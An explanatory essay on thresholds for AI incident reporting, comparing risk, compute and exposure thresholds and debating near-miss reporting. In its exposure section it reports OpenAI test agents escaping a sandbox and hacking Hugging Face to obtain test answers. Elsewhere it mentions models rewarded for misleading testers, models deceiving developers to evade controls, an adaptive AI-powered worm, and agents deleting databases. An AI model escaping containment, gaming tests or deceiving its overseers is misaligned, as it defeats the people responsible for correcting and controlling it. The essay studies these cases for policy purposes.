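A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes it from a capability threshold, which does not specify how much harm is acceptable. Under the risk threshold used in American aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight must not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators regard a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per year of a plant's operation, and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

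Both limits include a unit of exposure. A fleet that flies 10 million hours a year at the aviation limit would average about one such failure a century, and a fleet ten times larger would average one every ten years. OpenAI's and Anthropic's capability thresholds do not include a comparable unit.

Koessler and colleagues think that risk thresholds are better in principle, because harm is what society cares about, but that estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to base decisions on directly. They recommend that a company first decide how much risk is acceptable, then work out which capabilities would exceed it, and then mainly use those capability thresholds in its decisions. For misuse, that calculation might look like this:

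**expected deaths per year = actors with access × attempts per actor per year × added chance of success × deaths per success**

"Actors" here means people who would try to cause the harm. The added chance of success is the part a capability test can measure, by comparing people who have the model with people who don't.

As an invented example, suppose a company will accept at most 10 expected deaths a year from some type of weapon. It assumes that each actor makes 0.02 attempts a year and that a successful attack kills 50 people. Since 0.02 × 50 = 1, expected deaths a year equal the number of actors multiplied by the added chance of success. The capability threshold is therefore an added chance of 10 divided by the number of actors.

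| Who can use the model | Actors with access | Added chance of success at which expected deaths reach 10 a year |
|---|---|---|
| The public | 1,000 | 1 percentage point |
| Vetted organisations | 20 | 50 percentage points |
| The developer's own staff | 5 | None: even certain success gives only 5 deaths |

The answer is 10 divided by the number of actors with access. If the company does not know that number, it cannot calculate the answer, and it cannot get the number from a capability test.

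If a model adds 10 percentage points to the chance of success and only vetted organisations can use it, expected deaths are 20 × 0.1 = 2 a year, well under the limit. If a thief then publishes the weights and 1,000 actors get them, the figure rises to 100. A company that looked only at capability would see no reason to act, because the model's capability has not changed.

A company could respond by always assuming public access, which is a reasonable precaution because thieves can steal weights and nobody can recall them once they are public. But the company would then have to treat a closely guarded model like one that anyone can download. Koessler and colleagues warn that developers who ignore the likelihood of harm may set their thresholds too strictly, since harm might not follow if, for example, malicious actors lack access to the model. When Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos, a model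 with strong hacking skills, it limited access to vetted partners to reduce misuse and give defenders time to adapt, according to Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models*.

The uncertainty that makes risk thresholds hard to use also affects any capability threshold derived from them. If the true number of actors in the first row is 10,000, the threshold should be 0.1 percentage points instead of 1. With a capability threshold, though, the company makes its guess once, when it sets the threshold, and may never revisit it. Koessler and colleagues partly accept this point, saying that risk estimates should inform capability thresholds but not determine them.

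An average of ten deaths a year could also come from an attack that kills 10,000 people once in a thousand years. Regulators in other industries usually deal with this by setting several limits, with a lower permitted frequency for events that kill more people.

There is still little evidence on how capability leads to harm. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* (October 2026) reports that US adults were no more likely to face cyber incidents in September than in June, when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5. Three months is a short time, and a poll of individuals provides little evidence about attacks on companies. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that harm rises as soon as a more capable model comes out.

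### More capability from less training

Each year developers need less compute to reach the same level of capability. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives an older estimate that better methods had the effect of doubling the training budget every nine months, or multiplying it by about 2.5 each year. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives newer estimates ranging from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60 each year. If a dangerous ability takes 10^26 operations today, it would take 10^25 in about two years at the low end of that range and in less than seven months at the high end.

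A fixed compute threshold can therefore become too broad and too narrow at the same time. It covers more ordinary models as companies spend more on training, while improved methods make a model with a given dangerous ability more likely to fall below it.

Heim and Koessler reply that better methods are ordinary progress, not evasion, and that a developer that cuts compute while keeping the same methods still gets a weaker model. But *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four ways, taken from an earlier paper by Pistillo and Villalobos, to build a frontier model while staying below a threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse parts of other models, expand a model it already has, or use more compute when the model runs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one.

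Extra compute at the time of use ("inference") is the hardest of these for a training threshold to account for. Suppose a model writes working attack code in 5% of its attempts, and a program can check whether the code works. If each attempt were independent, 50 attempts would give a 92% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not fully independent, so the gain would be smaller, but the user can get it without training the model further. *Beyond Training* compared the existing compute-threshold regimes and found that none attaches a duty to inference. The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, according to a November 2026 analysis by Epoch AI. The same trained model can therefore become more capable and run in many more copies while the operation count that the law uses stays the same.

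Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machine, where its developer can't see what they do with it and so has nothing to report. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model in cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. This shows how briefly the leading closed developers have an ability to themselves, though it doesn't show that GLM-5.3 used less compute than the thresholds. Incident reports from those closed developers could give everyone else half a year's warning before a similar open model is available, which is an argument for covering them. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests that open models may need a lower threshold for some duties, because others can train them further and nobody can withdraw them.

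Findings like these support the computer scientist Sara Hooker, an early critic of compute thresholds. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes her view that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing". Heim and Koessler objected in 2024 that she had overlooked the difference between using a threshold as a filter and using it as a final judgement. They were right that the two uses differ, but a filter still has to pass dangerous models on to the next stage, and a fixed compute threshold will do that less reliably every year.

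### Harm from small systems

Some dangerous systems need very little compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool that researchers instructed to look for toxic molecules instead of safe ones. In under six hours it found tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical weapons. To cover such tools, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in 2025, set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. According to the article, officials probably could not check how much of a model's training data was biological, and in some fields the necessary compute may be too low for any threshold to be practical.

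A scandal over childcare benefits in the Netherlands shows that a system can contribute to serious harm without having any dangerous capability. From 2013 the Dutch tax administration used a self-learning risk model to select benefit applications for officials to check, and one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Over the years, officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. They often demanded the whole benefit back, sometimes tens of thousands of euros, which pushed many families into debt. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. That December the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million for processing nationality data unlawfully and in a discriminatory way.

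The algorithm was only one cause. Officials made the accusations, the repayment rules were exceptionally harsh, and some investigations did not start with the algorithm. But it influenced which applicants officials suspected across the whole country, and many applicants had low incomes and could not afford a mistake.

Such a system falls far below the EU's compute threshold. By the earlier formula, training a risk model with 1,000 parameters on a hundred passes over a million applications takes about 6 × 10^11 operations, which an ordinary laptop can do within a minute or so. The EU's threshold is about 17 trillion times higher. A threshold low enough to cover this model would also cover almost every statistical model that banks, shops and schools have built.

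### What defenders would change

Heim and Koessler argue that rules on how people use AI should deal with discrimination in hiring, education and public services, and that most requirements in a full system of AI law should not depend on compute. Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, recounts that the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act regulated AI by its uses, and that negotiators added duties for general-purpose models because a single model could support thousands of uses. The Act's high-risk list includes systems that decide who is eligible for public benefits, whatever their size.

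This is a good answer where such a law exists and requires reports. The EU's reporting duty will not apply until December 2027. SB 53 has no equivalent, so a state that relied on it alone would receive no reports about a system like the Dutch one.

Defenders would also update the threshold. The European Commission can already change the EU's figure without a new act of Parliament. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends fixed dates for review, because a survey found that American agencies review their rules more often when they have a clear interval. Which way the threshold should move is less obvious. Heim and Koessler point out that better training methods are a reason to lower it, while evidence that the covered models are fairly safe, or a growing burden on small companies, would be a reason to raise it. A regulator concerned with a particular dangerous ability will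 want to lower the threshold over time, while one concerned with the newest and least understood models will want to raise it as the largest models grow. Kumar and Manning found that a threshold tied to the largest training run so far would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year.

Some researchers would adjust the threshold automatically using "effective compute", which corrects for better methods much as economists correct prices for inflation. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure it. Under the estimates in *The Closing Window*, a threshold of 10^25 operations would fall after one year to 3.3 × 10^24 if methods improve slowly, or to 1.7 × 10^23 if they improve quickly. More than 200 models had already passed 10^23 operations when *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* appeared.

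The last proposal, from Heim and Koessler, is to combine compute with capability tests, to find the most capable models, and with the number of users, to find the most widely used. They reject user numbers as a first filter because nobody knows them before release. That objection is strong for duties that apply before release, such as testing a model or securing its weights, but much weaker for incident reporting, because by the time a model can hurt its users, the developer usually has some idea of how many there are. Compute remains useful for incidents that happen earlier, during training or internal deployment, when a model may have no outside users but can still deceive its developer or break into someone else's computer.

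## Thresholds set by exposure

Supporters of exposure thresholds want reporting duties to depend on how people use an AI system, what it can change and how many people it affects, even if training it took little computing power. They reason that a dangerous ability harms nobody until the system interacts with people, controls machines or influences decisions.

Van der Geest (2025) makes this case on human rights grounds in *Bigger Might Not Be Better*. She imagines a small language model that screens asylum applications. No compute threshold would cover the model, but its mistakes could deny someone protection or keep a family apart. She also cites a real case, the Dutch benefits system. She would keep compute as one input alongside capability tests, assessments of real effects and specific rules for fields such as health care and criminal justice.

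Exposure can also grow quickly after release. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) cites figures showing that ChatGPT grew from 140 million weekly users in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025. At a constant rate of harm per user, the number of people hurt each week would have grown about sixfold.

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that general-purpose models can pose threats through their capabilities, regardless of intended use. This is a good objection to a rule that considers only intended use. It is a weaker objection to an exposure threshold, because exposure includes people and systems that nobody meant the model to reach, though these are much harder to count than customers.

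### Reporting beyond frontier models

Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, apply this reasoning to New York's RAISE Act. The paper summarises a policy memo they published in October 2026 through Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab. They call the act an important step but say it does not let the state effectively monitor the risks from AI agents, open models or more efficient models.

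Two events from the summer of 2026 worried them. In one, OpenAI's models broke out of a security test and into another company's systems. In the other, which worried them more, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that AI models anyone can download and run locally could power a computer worm (a program that spreads from machine to machine) that changes its strategy as it spreads.

Matias and Zhang argue that a compute threshold cannot account for agents, and that better criteria would be an agent's autonomy, its deployment setting and the tools it can use. They also want reporting to cover the whole supply chain, including companies that build products on a model and companies that use those products, because developers often can't see what happens to their open-weight models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the RAISE Act and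 SB 53 currently place obligations only on model developers.

Matias and Zhang also raise concerns about the quality of reports. No standards exist for describing an AI incident or analysing it afterwards, so reports from different companies may not be comparable. Reinforcement learning can reward models for misleading testers and investigators, and researchers have no reliable way to prevent this. The act also gives some companies reasons to avoid reporting. Matias and Zhang propose common standards, systems that make reporting cheaper, and strong rules for documenting and minimising conflicts of interest.

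Better standards would help under any threshold. The proposal to replace compute is harder to put into practice because a threshold requires something that can be counted, and "deployment context" and "autonomy" have no natural unit.

### Four ways to measure exposure

**People.** A threshold on people should count everyone the system's output affects. The number of users is the simplest measure, but users are not always the people at risk. A few hundred officials might use a benefits-screening model that affects a million families. An employer that buys a CV-screening tool is one customer, but the tool may reject thousands of applicants who never hear of it. The EU considers the number of registered business and end users when it designates a model, but this is only a rough guide to how many people the model affects.

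An exposure threshold that counts people gives the same weight to someone who asks a chatbot for one recipe and someone who confides in it every night. Mengesha and colleagues note that in several reported suicides, the person had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot. Counting conversations captures this heavy use. For a system that approves loans or flags tax returns, the natural unit is the decision, and for a driverless car it is the mile.

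Exposure can also be measured by an agent's permissions and reach, meaning which accounts, files, machines and outside services it can access and whether it can change them. An agent that can only read a calendar exposes its user to less risk than one that can also send payments. NIST lists several ways to classify an agent's tools, including whether they can write as well as read, how severe the possible harm is, whether their actions can be reversed, and how far the agent can use them without human intervention. A permissions threshold could cover, for example, any agent that can move money without a person's approval, even if only ten companies use it.

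**Vulnerable users.** Two services with the same number of users can have very different kinds of users. Character.AI, a companion app popular with teenagers, had 45 million monthly users in 2025, according to figures that Mengesha and colleagues cite. A threshold of 100 million users would leave it out, even though many of the best-known suicide cases involve teenagers. A regulator could set a lower threshold for services that many children use. But a company can count vulnerable users only by asking for their ages or looking for signs of illness in their conversations, which takes away some of their privacy.

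Ranking AI systems by number of users can give the opposite order from ranking them by what they can access. A homework chatbot may have ten million young users and no access to anything outside the chat window, while a payment agent with 50 corporate customers can empty their accounts. A law whose only threshold is "widely used" in effect measures exposure by number of users.

### What agents can do with their tools

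*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, provides the best public evidence on permissions. It covers 177,436 tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026 using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from Anthropic for connecting AI models to other software. A tool might let an agent search a database, control a web browser or transfer cryptocurrency.

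Stein used a language model to sort the tools into three types. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent. He also separated tools for a constrained setting, such as one company's booking service, from general-purpose tools, such as a browser, that can operate almost anywhere. He estimated use by counting downloads.

Action tools rose from 27% of downloads to 65% over the 16 months. General-purpose tools rose from 41% to 50%, and 94% of general-purpose downloads were of tools that could act. Most tools were for software development, but the number of MCP servers (packages of tools) that could make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

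An agent's permissions matter for reporting because the same mistake does more damage when the agent can act. A model that wrongly concludes a database is obsolete can only give bad advice if it has read-only access, but it can delete the database if it has the right tool. Stein cites cases in which agents deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records. Often nobody has decided how much an agent may do. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) quotes a warning from documentation that an MCP server on a user's machine "runs with your user account permissions". An agent with a general-purpose tool on such a server may be able to open or delete whatever its user can.

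Stein's study does not measure how many agents hold a given permission, and a regulator would need that number to set a threshold. Matias and Zhang cite the study as showing that half of downloaded agents operate in unconstrained environments, but it counted tools, and one agent can have dozens. The download figures measure installations, and an installed tool may run a million times or never. Stein had download data for only about a fifth of the servers, and he counted each installation as one use of every tool in the package. The data also exclude private tools and the ready-made connections inside products such as ChatGPT. The shift towards action is probably too large for these problems to explain.

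### Exposure without public users

A model can expose outsiders to harm before its developer releases it. On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its own agents were responsible (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). OpenAI had been testing the hacking ability of agents built on two models, one of them unreleased. It had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity and put the agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access. The agents exploited a previously unknown software flaw to get online, then hacked Hugging Face to obtain the answers to the test.

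The unreleased model had no public users, so a threshold based on user numbers would have missed it. A threshold based on official permissions would have missed it too, because OpenAI had not given it internet access. Its exposure depended on what the agents could reach if the sandbox failed. A developer can estimate this before a test by checking whether the machines have any path to the internet, which passwords are stored on them, how many agents will run and for how long.

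According to *Scaling Securely*, a page from the American think tank IAPS, frontier companies run their most capable models internally for weeks before release. Arnold and Llerena expect developers to be the earliest and most sophisticated users of their own models, often with fewer safeguards than the public versions have. They want transparency laws to focus less on public deployment and more on models that only the developer can use. An exposure threshold can cover these models if it is based on the number of systems a model can reach, but one based on the number of customers will miss the period before release, when a model may be least restricted.

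### How European finance counts affected clients

Under the EU's DORA, banks, insurers and other financial firms must report major IT incidents, and the rules define "major" partly by how many clients an incident affects. Gomez and colleagues list these thresholds:

- more than 10% of users, or more than 100,000 clients;
- a duration of more than 24 hours;
- effects in two or more EU member states;
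- a financial impact of more than €100,000.

Under the delegated regulation that contains these thresholds, an incident is major if it affects a critical service and crosses at least two of them, or one of them and another on the regulation's list, such as data loss or damage to the firm's reputation. The main exception is that a successful malicious break-in that may lead to data loss needs no second threshold. The two client figures are alternatives, so an incident that exceeds both counts as crossing only one threshold.

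Suppose a payment failure affects 60,000 of a bank's 500,000 clients for 30 hours. That is 12% of clients and more than a day, which crosses the client and duration thresholds, so the bank must report it. If the bank fixes the failure within an hour, at a cost of €50,000 and with no effects abroad, the failure crosses only the client threshold and the bank doesn't have to report it. At a bank with 5 million clients, the same 60,000 people would be only 1.2% of clients, so even the 30-hour failure would cross only the duration threshold.

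The bank does not have to show that any client lost money. It must also add together incidents with the same root cause, as Gomez and colleagues point out, so it can't treat one fault as a series of unrelated small failures. SB 53's catastrophe threshold, by contrast, applies to each incident separately.

A similar trigger would work for some AI failures. If a faulty update made a chatbot give dangerous medical advice to millions of people for two days, the company could count the users and the hours long before anyone knew who had followed the advice. But the figures would need to change. For a service with 850 million weekly users, 100,000 people is about 0.01% and 10% is 85 million, so the 100,000-person threshold would be far stricter than the 10% threshold.

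DORA's approach suits failures with a beginning and an end, but not what Gomez and colleagues call standing conditions, such as the psychological harm that chatbots may do to a small share of their users every week. The number of affected users would always exceed a fixed threshold, so a regulator would learn nothing new from the reports. Gomez and colleagues suggest watching for abnormal changes against an agreed tolerance instead. To do that, a regulator has to know whether harm is rising because the system has become more dangerous or because more people use it.

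### Separating wider use from greater danger

A rising number of AI incidents could mean that journalists are reporting more of them, that more people are using AI, or that each use has become more dangerous. Mengesha and colleagues try to separate these causes by comparing two periods, using a method from epidemiology.

An analyst starts by writing a monitoring question in the form "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?", where S is the subject at risk, O is the opportunity for harm, R is the risk event and T is the timeframe. The subject and the opportunity define exposure, and the risk event defines harm. Writing the question first prevents the analyst from counting teenage suicides one year and all harmful chatbot answers the next.

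The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for each period, using the best available tier of evidence:

1. a direct count from an authoritative source, such as official crash reports;
2. an estimate that combines several partial sources;
3. a range from experts, if no usable figures exist;
4. no estimate, if the experts cannot agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100.

Public databases of news stories can provide a minimum estimate of harm but show trends poorly. For the self-harm question described below, the AI Incident Database had 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. A language model that read the entries estimated 2 harmful conversations in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Almost all of the increase came from two entries that described broad patterns instead of single events, one of them based on a statement by OpenAI about its users.

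Dividing harm by exposure gives a harm rate for each period. The direction of that rate and the direction of exposure place the question in one of four trajectories:

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm rate rising** | Escalating: act urgently | Concentrating: protect the people still exposed |
| **Harm rate falling** | Mitigating: keep monitoring | Receding: continue the present strategy |

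If the evidence can't settle one of the directions, the answer is "unclassifiable".

Driverless cars are a comparatively easy case, because American companies must report certain crashes to the road safety regulator. Crashes with injury or property damage rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, while the estimated distance driven rose from 57 million to 187 million miles. The rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.5 crashes per million miles, so the trajectory is "mitigating" even though crashes nearly doubled.

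### Chatbots and self-harm

The paper's main example is harder to estimate. Mengesha and colleagues consider conversations in which American users sought a chatbot's support with suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and ask in how many the chatbot encouraged these or failed to discourage them. Nobody publishes a count, so they used second-tier evidence.

The exposure estimate starts with ChatGPT's user numbers, scales them up to cover other chatbots by share of web traffic, and takes the roughly 18% of users who are in the United States. This gives 34 million weekly American users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. The estimate then assumes that about 0.15% of all these users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, the rate OpenAI reported for its own weekly users.

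The estimate of harm is based on OpenAI's tests of how its models respond in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. By this estimate, ChatGPT's default model gave an undesired response in about 60% of these conversations until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 relative to 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
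| Conversations with a harmful response (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Harm rate | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.56 times |

The last figure is the growth in harm divided by the growth in exposure, or 1.7/3, which is about 0.57. The paper prints the fraction upside down, as 3/1.7 = 0.55, but its result is close to the correct value.

At the 2024 rate, 12 million conversations would have produced 7.2 million harmful responses. Better responses avoided 3.2 million of those, but use grew so much that there were still 1.6 million more harmful responses than the year before. A regulator that saw only the total would conclude that chatbots had become more dangerous, while seeing only the rate might lead it to conclude that the problem no longer needed attention.

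The annual figures also don't show changes within 2025. On the paper's assumptions, the number of users grew about sevenfold between January 2024 and December 2025, while the share of undesired responses fell from 60% to 8%. The number of harmful responses per week therefore ended slightly below its starting level, after a large rise in between. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier cannot detect a rise and fall within a period.

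The method allows for uncertainty by treating each of the four estimates as the middle of a range. It assumes that the harm figures could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction and the exposure figures by a factor of 1.5, and draws random values from those ranges many times. The result is 58.6% mitigating, 31.6% unclassifiable and 9.8% escalating, but these percentages are not simple shares of the draws. The harm rate falls in about 82% of draws and rises in about 14%. The method gives the four trajectories a combined weight roughly equal to the gap between those two figures and calls the rest unclassifiable, so the 31.6% mostly reflects disagreement between draws about the direction of the rate.

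The biggest weakness, which the percentages do not capture, is how much depends on one company. This example calculates harm by multiplying exposure by the share of responses that were undesired in OpenAI's tests, so dividing harm by exposure gives back OpenAI's test result, averaged over the year. The finding that the rate fell is therefore OpenAI's finding about its own models, extended to every other chatbot. The tests also used deliberately difficult conversations, so rates of 60% or 33% are probably too high for ordinary ones.

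ChatGPT's share of users fell to about 60% over the two years, so the extension to other companies matters more. Google had published no comparable figure for Gemini by May 2026, and companion apps may respond quite differently because their designers want them to agree with users. The example is good evidence that total harm and the rate of harm can move in opposite directions, but weak evidence about how dangerous American chatbots were in 2025.

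### What is hard to count

An exposure threshold will cover popular systems that can do little damage, such as a spelling checker with 200 million users, and might miss a closely guarded model that could help cause a catastrophe. Covering the spelling checker is tolerable because its maker would seldom have anything to report. Missing the dangerous model is a serious problem for any threshold that counts only people, and measuring what a model could reach if a safeguard failed solves only part of it.

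Heim and Koessler's objection about unknown user numbers mostly concerns duties that apply before release, but the numbers can still change quickly afterwards. According to Matias and Zhang, Meta's Muse agent system, released in September 2026, soon had more than four million users. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to publish their average monthly users every six months, and places extra duties on those with at least 45 million in the EU. A six-month interval would be too long for AI.

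That law also addresses the complaint that only the companies know how people use their products. The *2025 AI Agent Index* found no clear public information even on where companies deploy AI agents, but a legislature can require developers to disclose usage figures. It could also require every incident report to state how many people or conversations the system reached in the same period, which would give regulators the exposure figures that Mengesha and colleagues had to estimate.

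Disclosure doesn't help when no single company has the figure. A developer may know that a hospital sent its model a million requests, but only the hospital knows how many patients they concerned. Employers may not know which agents their staff have installed. *Detecting Shadow AI* tested software that looks for unapproved agents on company computers, and its catalogue missed tools that users had set up inside individual project folders. Extending the duty to companies that deploy AI, as Matias and Zhang suggest, would fill many of these gaps but not all.

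The use of open-weight models is even harder to count, because one download may lead to no use or to copies on a thousand machines. Cloud companies and other businesses that run these models for customers could report their usage numbers, so exposure thresholds remain possible for commercial use. The counting problem remains for people who run a model on their own hardware, including anyone who builds a worm like the one from Toronto.

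Exposure works worst as a threshold for deliberate misuse. Mengesha and colleagues write that "attackers declare nothing", and failed attacks usually go unreported. When they tried to classify AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial companies, they had no count of attempted attacks. In one set of figures, breaches at those companies fell from 117 to 50 in a year, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. They attributed the fall mainly to changes in who supplied the data. They also found investment scams that use deepfakes unclassifiable. Americans filed about 48,000 complaints of investment fraud in 2024 and 73,000 in 2025, but nobody knows how many people the scammers approached.

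As a partial remedy, Stein suggests watching for rising downloads of tools that make crime easier, such as password-guessing programs. That could give some warning before losses appear, but only while criminals rely on public tools. Stein accepts that his method will stop working if AI agents build their own tools as they need them. In February 2026, 62% of newly published MCP servers showed signs that an AI agent had helped write them.

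## Reporting only after harm, or reporting near misses too

Even a law that covers the right developers will give little warning if they have to report only after deaths, injuries or other harm. Supporters of this limit accept this because they want a duty that companies can understand and authorities can check. Opponents want developers to report near misses too, because people can often spot a dangerous failure several times before it hurts anyone.

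### The case for waiting for harm

Outsiders can verify that a person died or a substation burned down. But a near miss is partly a claim about something that did not happen, so a company and a regulator can agree on every fact about an event and still disagree about whether it was a near miss.

Companies that face fines for not reporting also need to know what the law requires. Wei and Heim describe how car makers behaved when American rules did not make clear which documents about safety defects they had to hand over. Manufacturers denied the defects, gave the regulator confusing answers, and said the problems had nothing to do with safety. One later recalled vehicles for the same problems the regulator had identified. A vague duty to report near misses would give AI companies similar room to evade it, and the companies that reported most candidly would look the most dangerous.

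Other industries mostly follow this reasoning. Wei and Heim studied nine: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and health care. Reporting is generally mandatory for severe harm and voluntary for near misses. Exceptions include the US requirement that medical device makers report malfunctions.

Requiring reports only after harm also exposes less confidential work. Many near misses happen while a developer is testing an unreleased model, and a report about one could reveal research plans or a weakness that attackers can still use. Companies may also worry that people suing them will obtain the reports. Wei and Heim cite research suggesting that firms that fear this may deliberately keep fewer records, which would leave investigators with less evidence.

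Technology lobbyists have made a broader version of the argument. The Chamber of Progress, an industry association, objected that SB 53 would make developers prepare for "hypothetical risks rather than addressing actual, demonstrable harms", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety*. Its policy director had made a similar objection to SB 1047, a stricter California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, urging lawmakers in *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition* to focus on "real-life bad actors and harms". The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024) called SB 1047 vague and asked whether a developer could ever reasonably proceed with a model that a third party might later misuse.

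These groups objected to the bills as a whole, but their reasoning also applies to near-miss reporting, because a company can count the injuries that happened but has to guess at those that might have. The industry was not united, however, and Anthropic supported SB 53.

### How SB 53's trigger changed

The draft of SB 53 that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed in July 2025 would have required developers to report any unauthorised access to a model's weights, whether or not anyone was hurt. They would also have had to report any case in which a model deceived them to get around their controls, except in a test designed to elicit deception. By September, legislators had narrowed these requirements to access that results in death or injury and deception that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

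Both amendments reduce the number of reports, but only the first makes the duty clearer. Under the July version of the deception clause, a developer could have studied its logs and decided whether the model had deceived it. Under the amended clause, the developer must also judge whether the deception made a disaster more likely. Opponents had complained about hypothetical risks, but developers must now assess one to know whether they have to report.

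### The case for near misses

Catastrophes are too rare to learn from by looking for patterns across many cases. But the same failure may happen earlier in circumstances where it does little damage. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and operators who misread the situation cut the flow of emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and they found the open valve after about 20 minutes. Eighteen months later, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania while the reactor was at nearly full power. Operators made the same mistake, and about half the core melted.

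After the first event, an engineer at the company that designed both reactors urged it to warn its customers, but no warning reached the operators at Three Mile Island in time. The regulator also knew about the first event, so a report alone would not have prevented the second. Someone also had to work out what the first event meant for other plants and tell them. The accident at Three Mile Island caused no known deaths or injuries, so a reporting trigger that required a death or injury would not have covered even a partial meltdown.

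Governor Newsom's message vetoing SB 1047, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, said that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but also that regulation had to be based on empirical evidence. Near-miss reports provide some of that evidence before a catastrophe, because they describe what AI systems actually did. Writing a report is also a much smaller burden on a developer than delaying a release. People who oppose regulating hypothetical risks therefore have a reason to want these reports, provided that the duty to report is clear.

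Leaving near misses to voluntary reporting also has drawbacks. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, found that voluntary systems in health care missed incidents and produced data that researchers could not compare. They define an AI incident as one in which someone has experienced harm, but they would combine mandatory reports, voluntary reports and reports from the public.

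### What near-miss ratios can prove

Near misses are usually more common than injuries, which makes them an attractive source of data. In the hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, there were between four and five harmless incidents for every harmful one, and more than 80 for every one that did major harm. They also cite an estimate that near misses happen up to 300 times as often as harmful events.

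These ratios depend heavily on what people count. The figure of 300 is the top of a range, not an average. The hospital figures cover only incidents that somebody reported, so a ward where nurses report every slip will have a higher ratio than an equally safe ward where they report only serious mistakes. In a harmless incident, a nurse may have noticed the wrong drug in time, or the patient may have taken it and been fine. Some safety specialists would call only the first a near miss.

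The study shows that this hospital would have lost most of its reports if it had recorded only incidents that caused harm, but not that harmless incidents have the same causes as fatal ones. Wei and Heim cite research from 1999 finding that fewer near misses can mean fewer harmful events, but this depends on which near misses a company counts. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. An independent panel later found that BP had mistaken a falling rate of personal injuries for a sign that it was controlling the risk of fires and explosions at its refineries. An AI developer could make a similar mistake by treating a fall in wrong answers as evidence that its agents were less likely to break into other companies' systems.

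Nobody can yet calculate the ratio of near misses to catastrophes for AI, because there is no agreed count of near misses and no catastrophe to compare it with. Suppose regulators had collected 300 similar near misses, none of which ended in catastrophe. If each had the same independent chance of ending in one, the regulators could say with 95% confidence only that this chance was below about 1%. At 1%, another 300 near misses would lead to three catastrophes on average. Wei and Heim say only that near misses may be valuable for AI if they are as common, relative to harm, as in other industries.

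### Reactors, aircraft and laboratories

Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, looks for models in nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous organisms. He chose these fields because their worst accidents could kill thousands of people within months, as he thinks future AI systems might. American authorities in all three require reports of some events that hurt nobody, and they define many of these by what a worker can observe:

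- **Nuclear power:** The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires a report when certain safety systems activate, such as those that shut down the reactor or cool its core in an emergency.
- **Aviation:** The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) requires a report of a fire in flight, a crew member too ill or injured to work, or an engine part that breaks and throws debris anywhere except out of the exhaust.
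- **Biology:** The National Institutes of Health requires a report within 24 hours when an organism covered by its rules escapes containment, for example in a spill, even if nobody came close to falling ill.

In 2024 the operator of a nuclear plant in Connecticut reported that the plant's secondary containment had not worked for eight hours. This barrier helps keep radioactive material out of the environment if the core melts. There was no sign that the core was about to melt, and the operator did not have to estimate how many people a meltdown would have killed.

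The NRC's rules do include hypothetical questions. A plant must report an event that could have disabled the backup system for removing heat from the reactor, even if the system kept working or nobody needed it. This question is narrow enough for engineers to answer by examining pumps, valves and power supplies, without predicting a whole accident.

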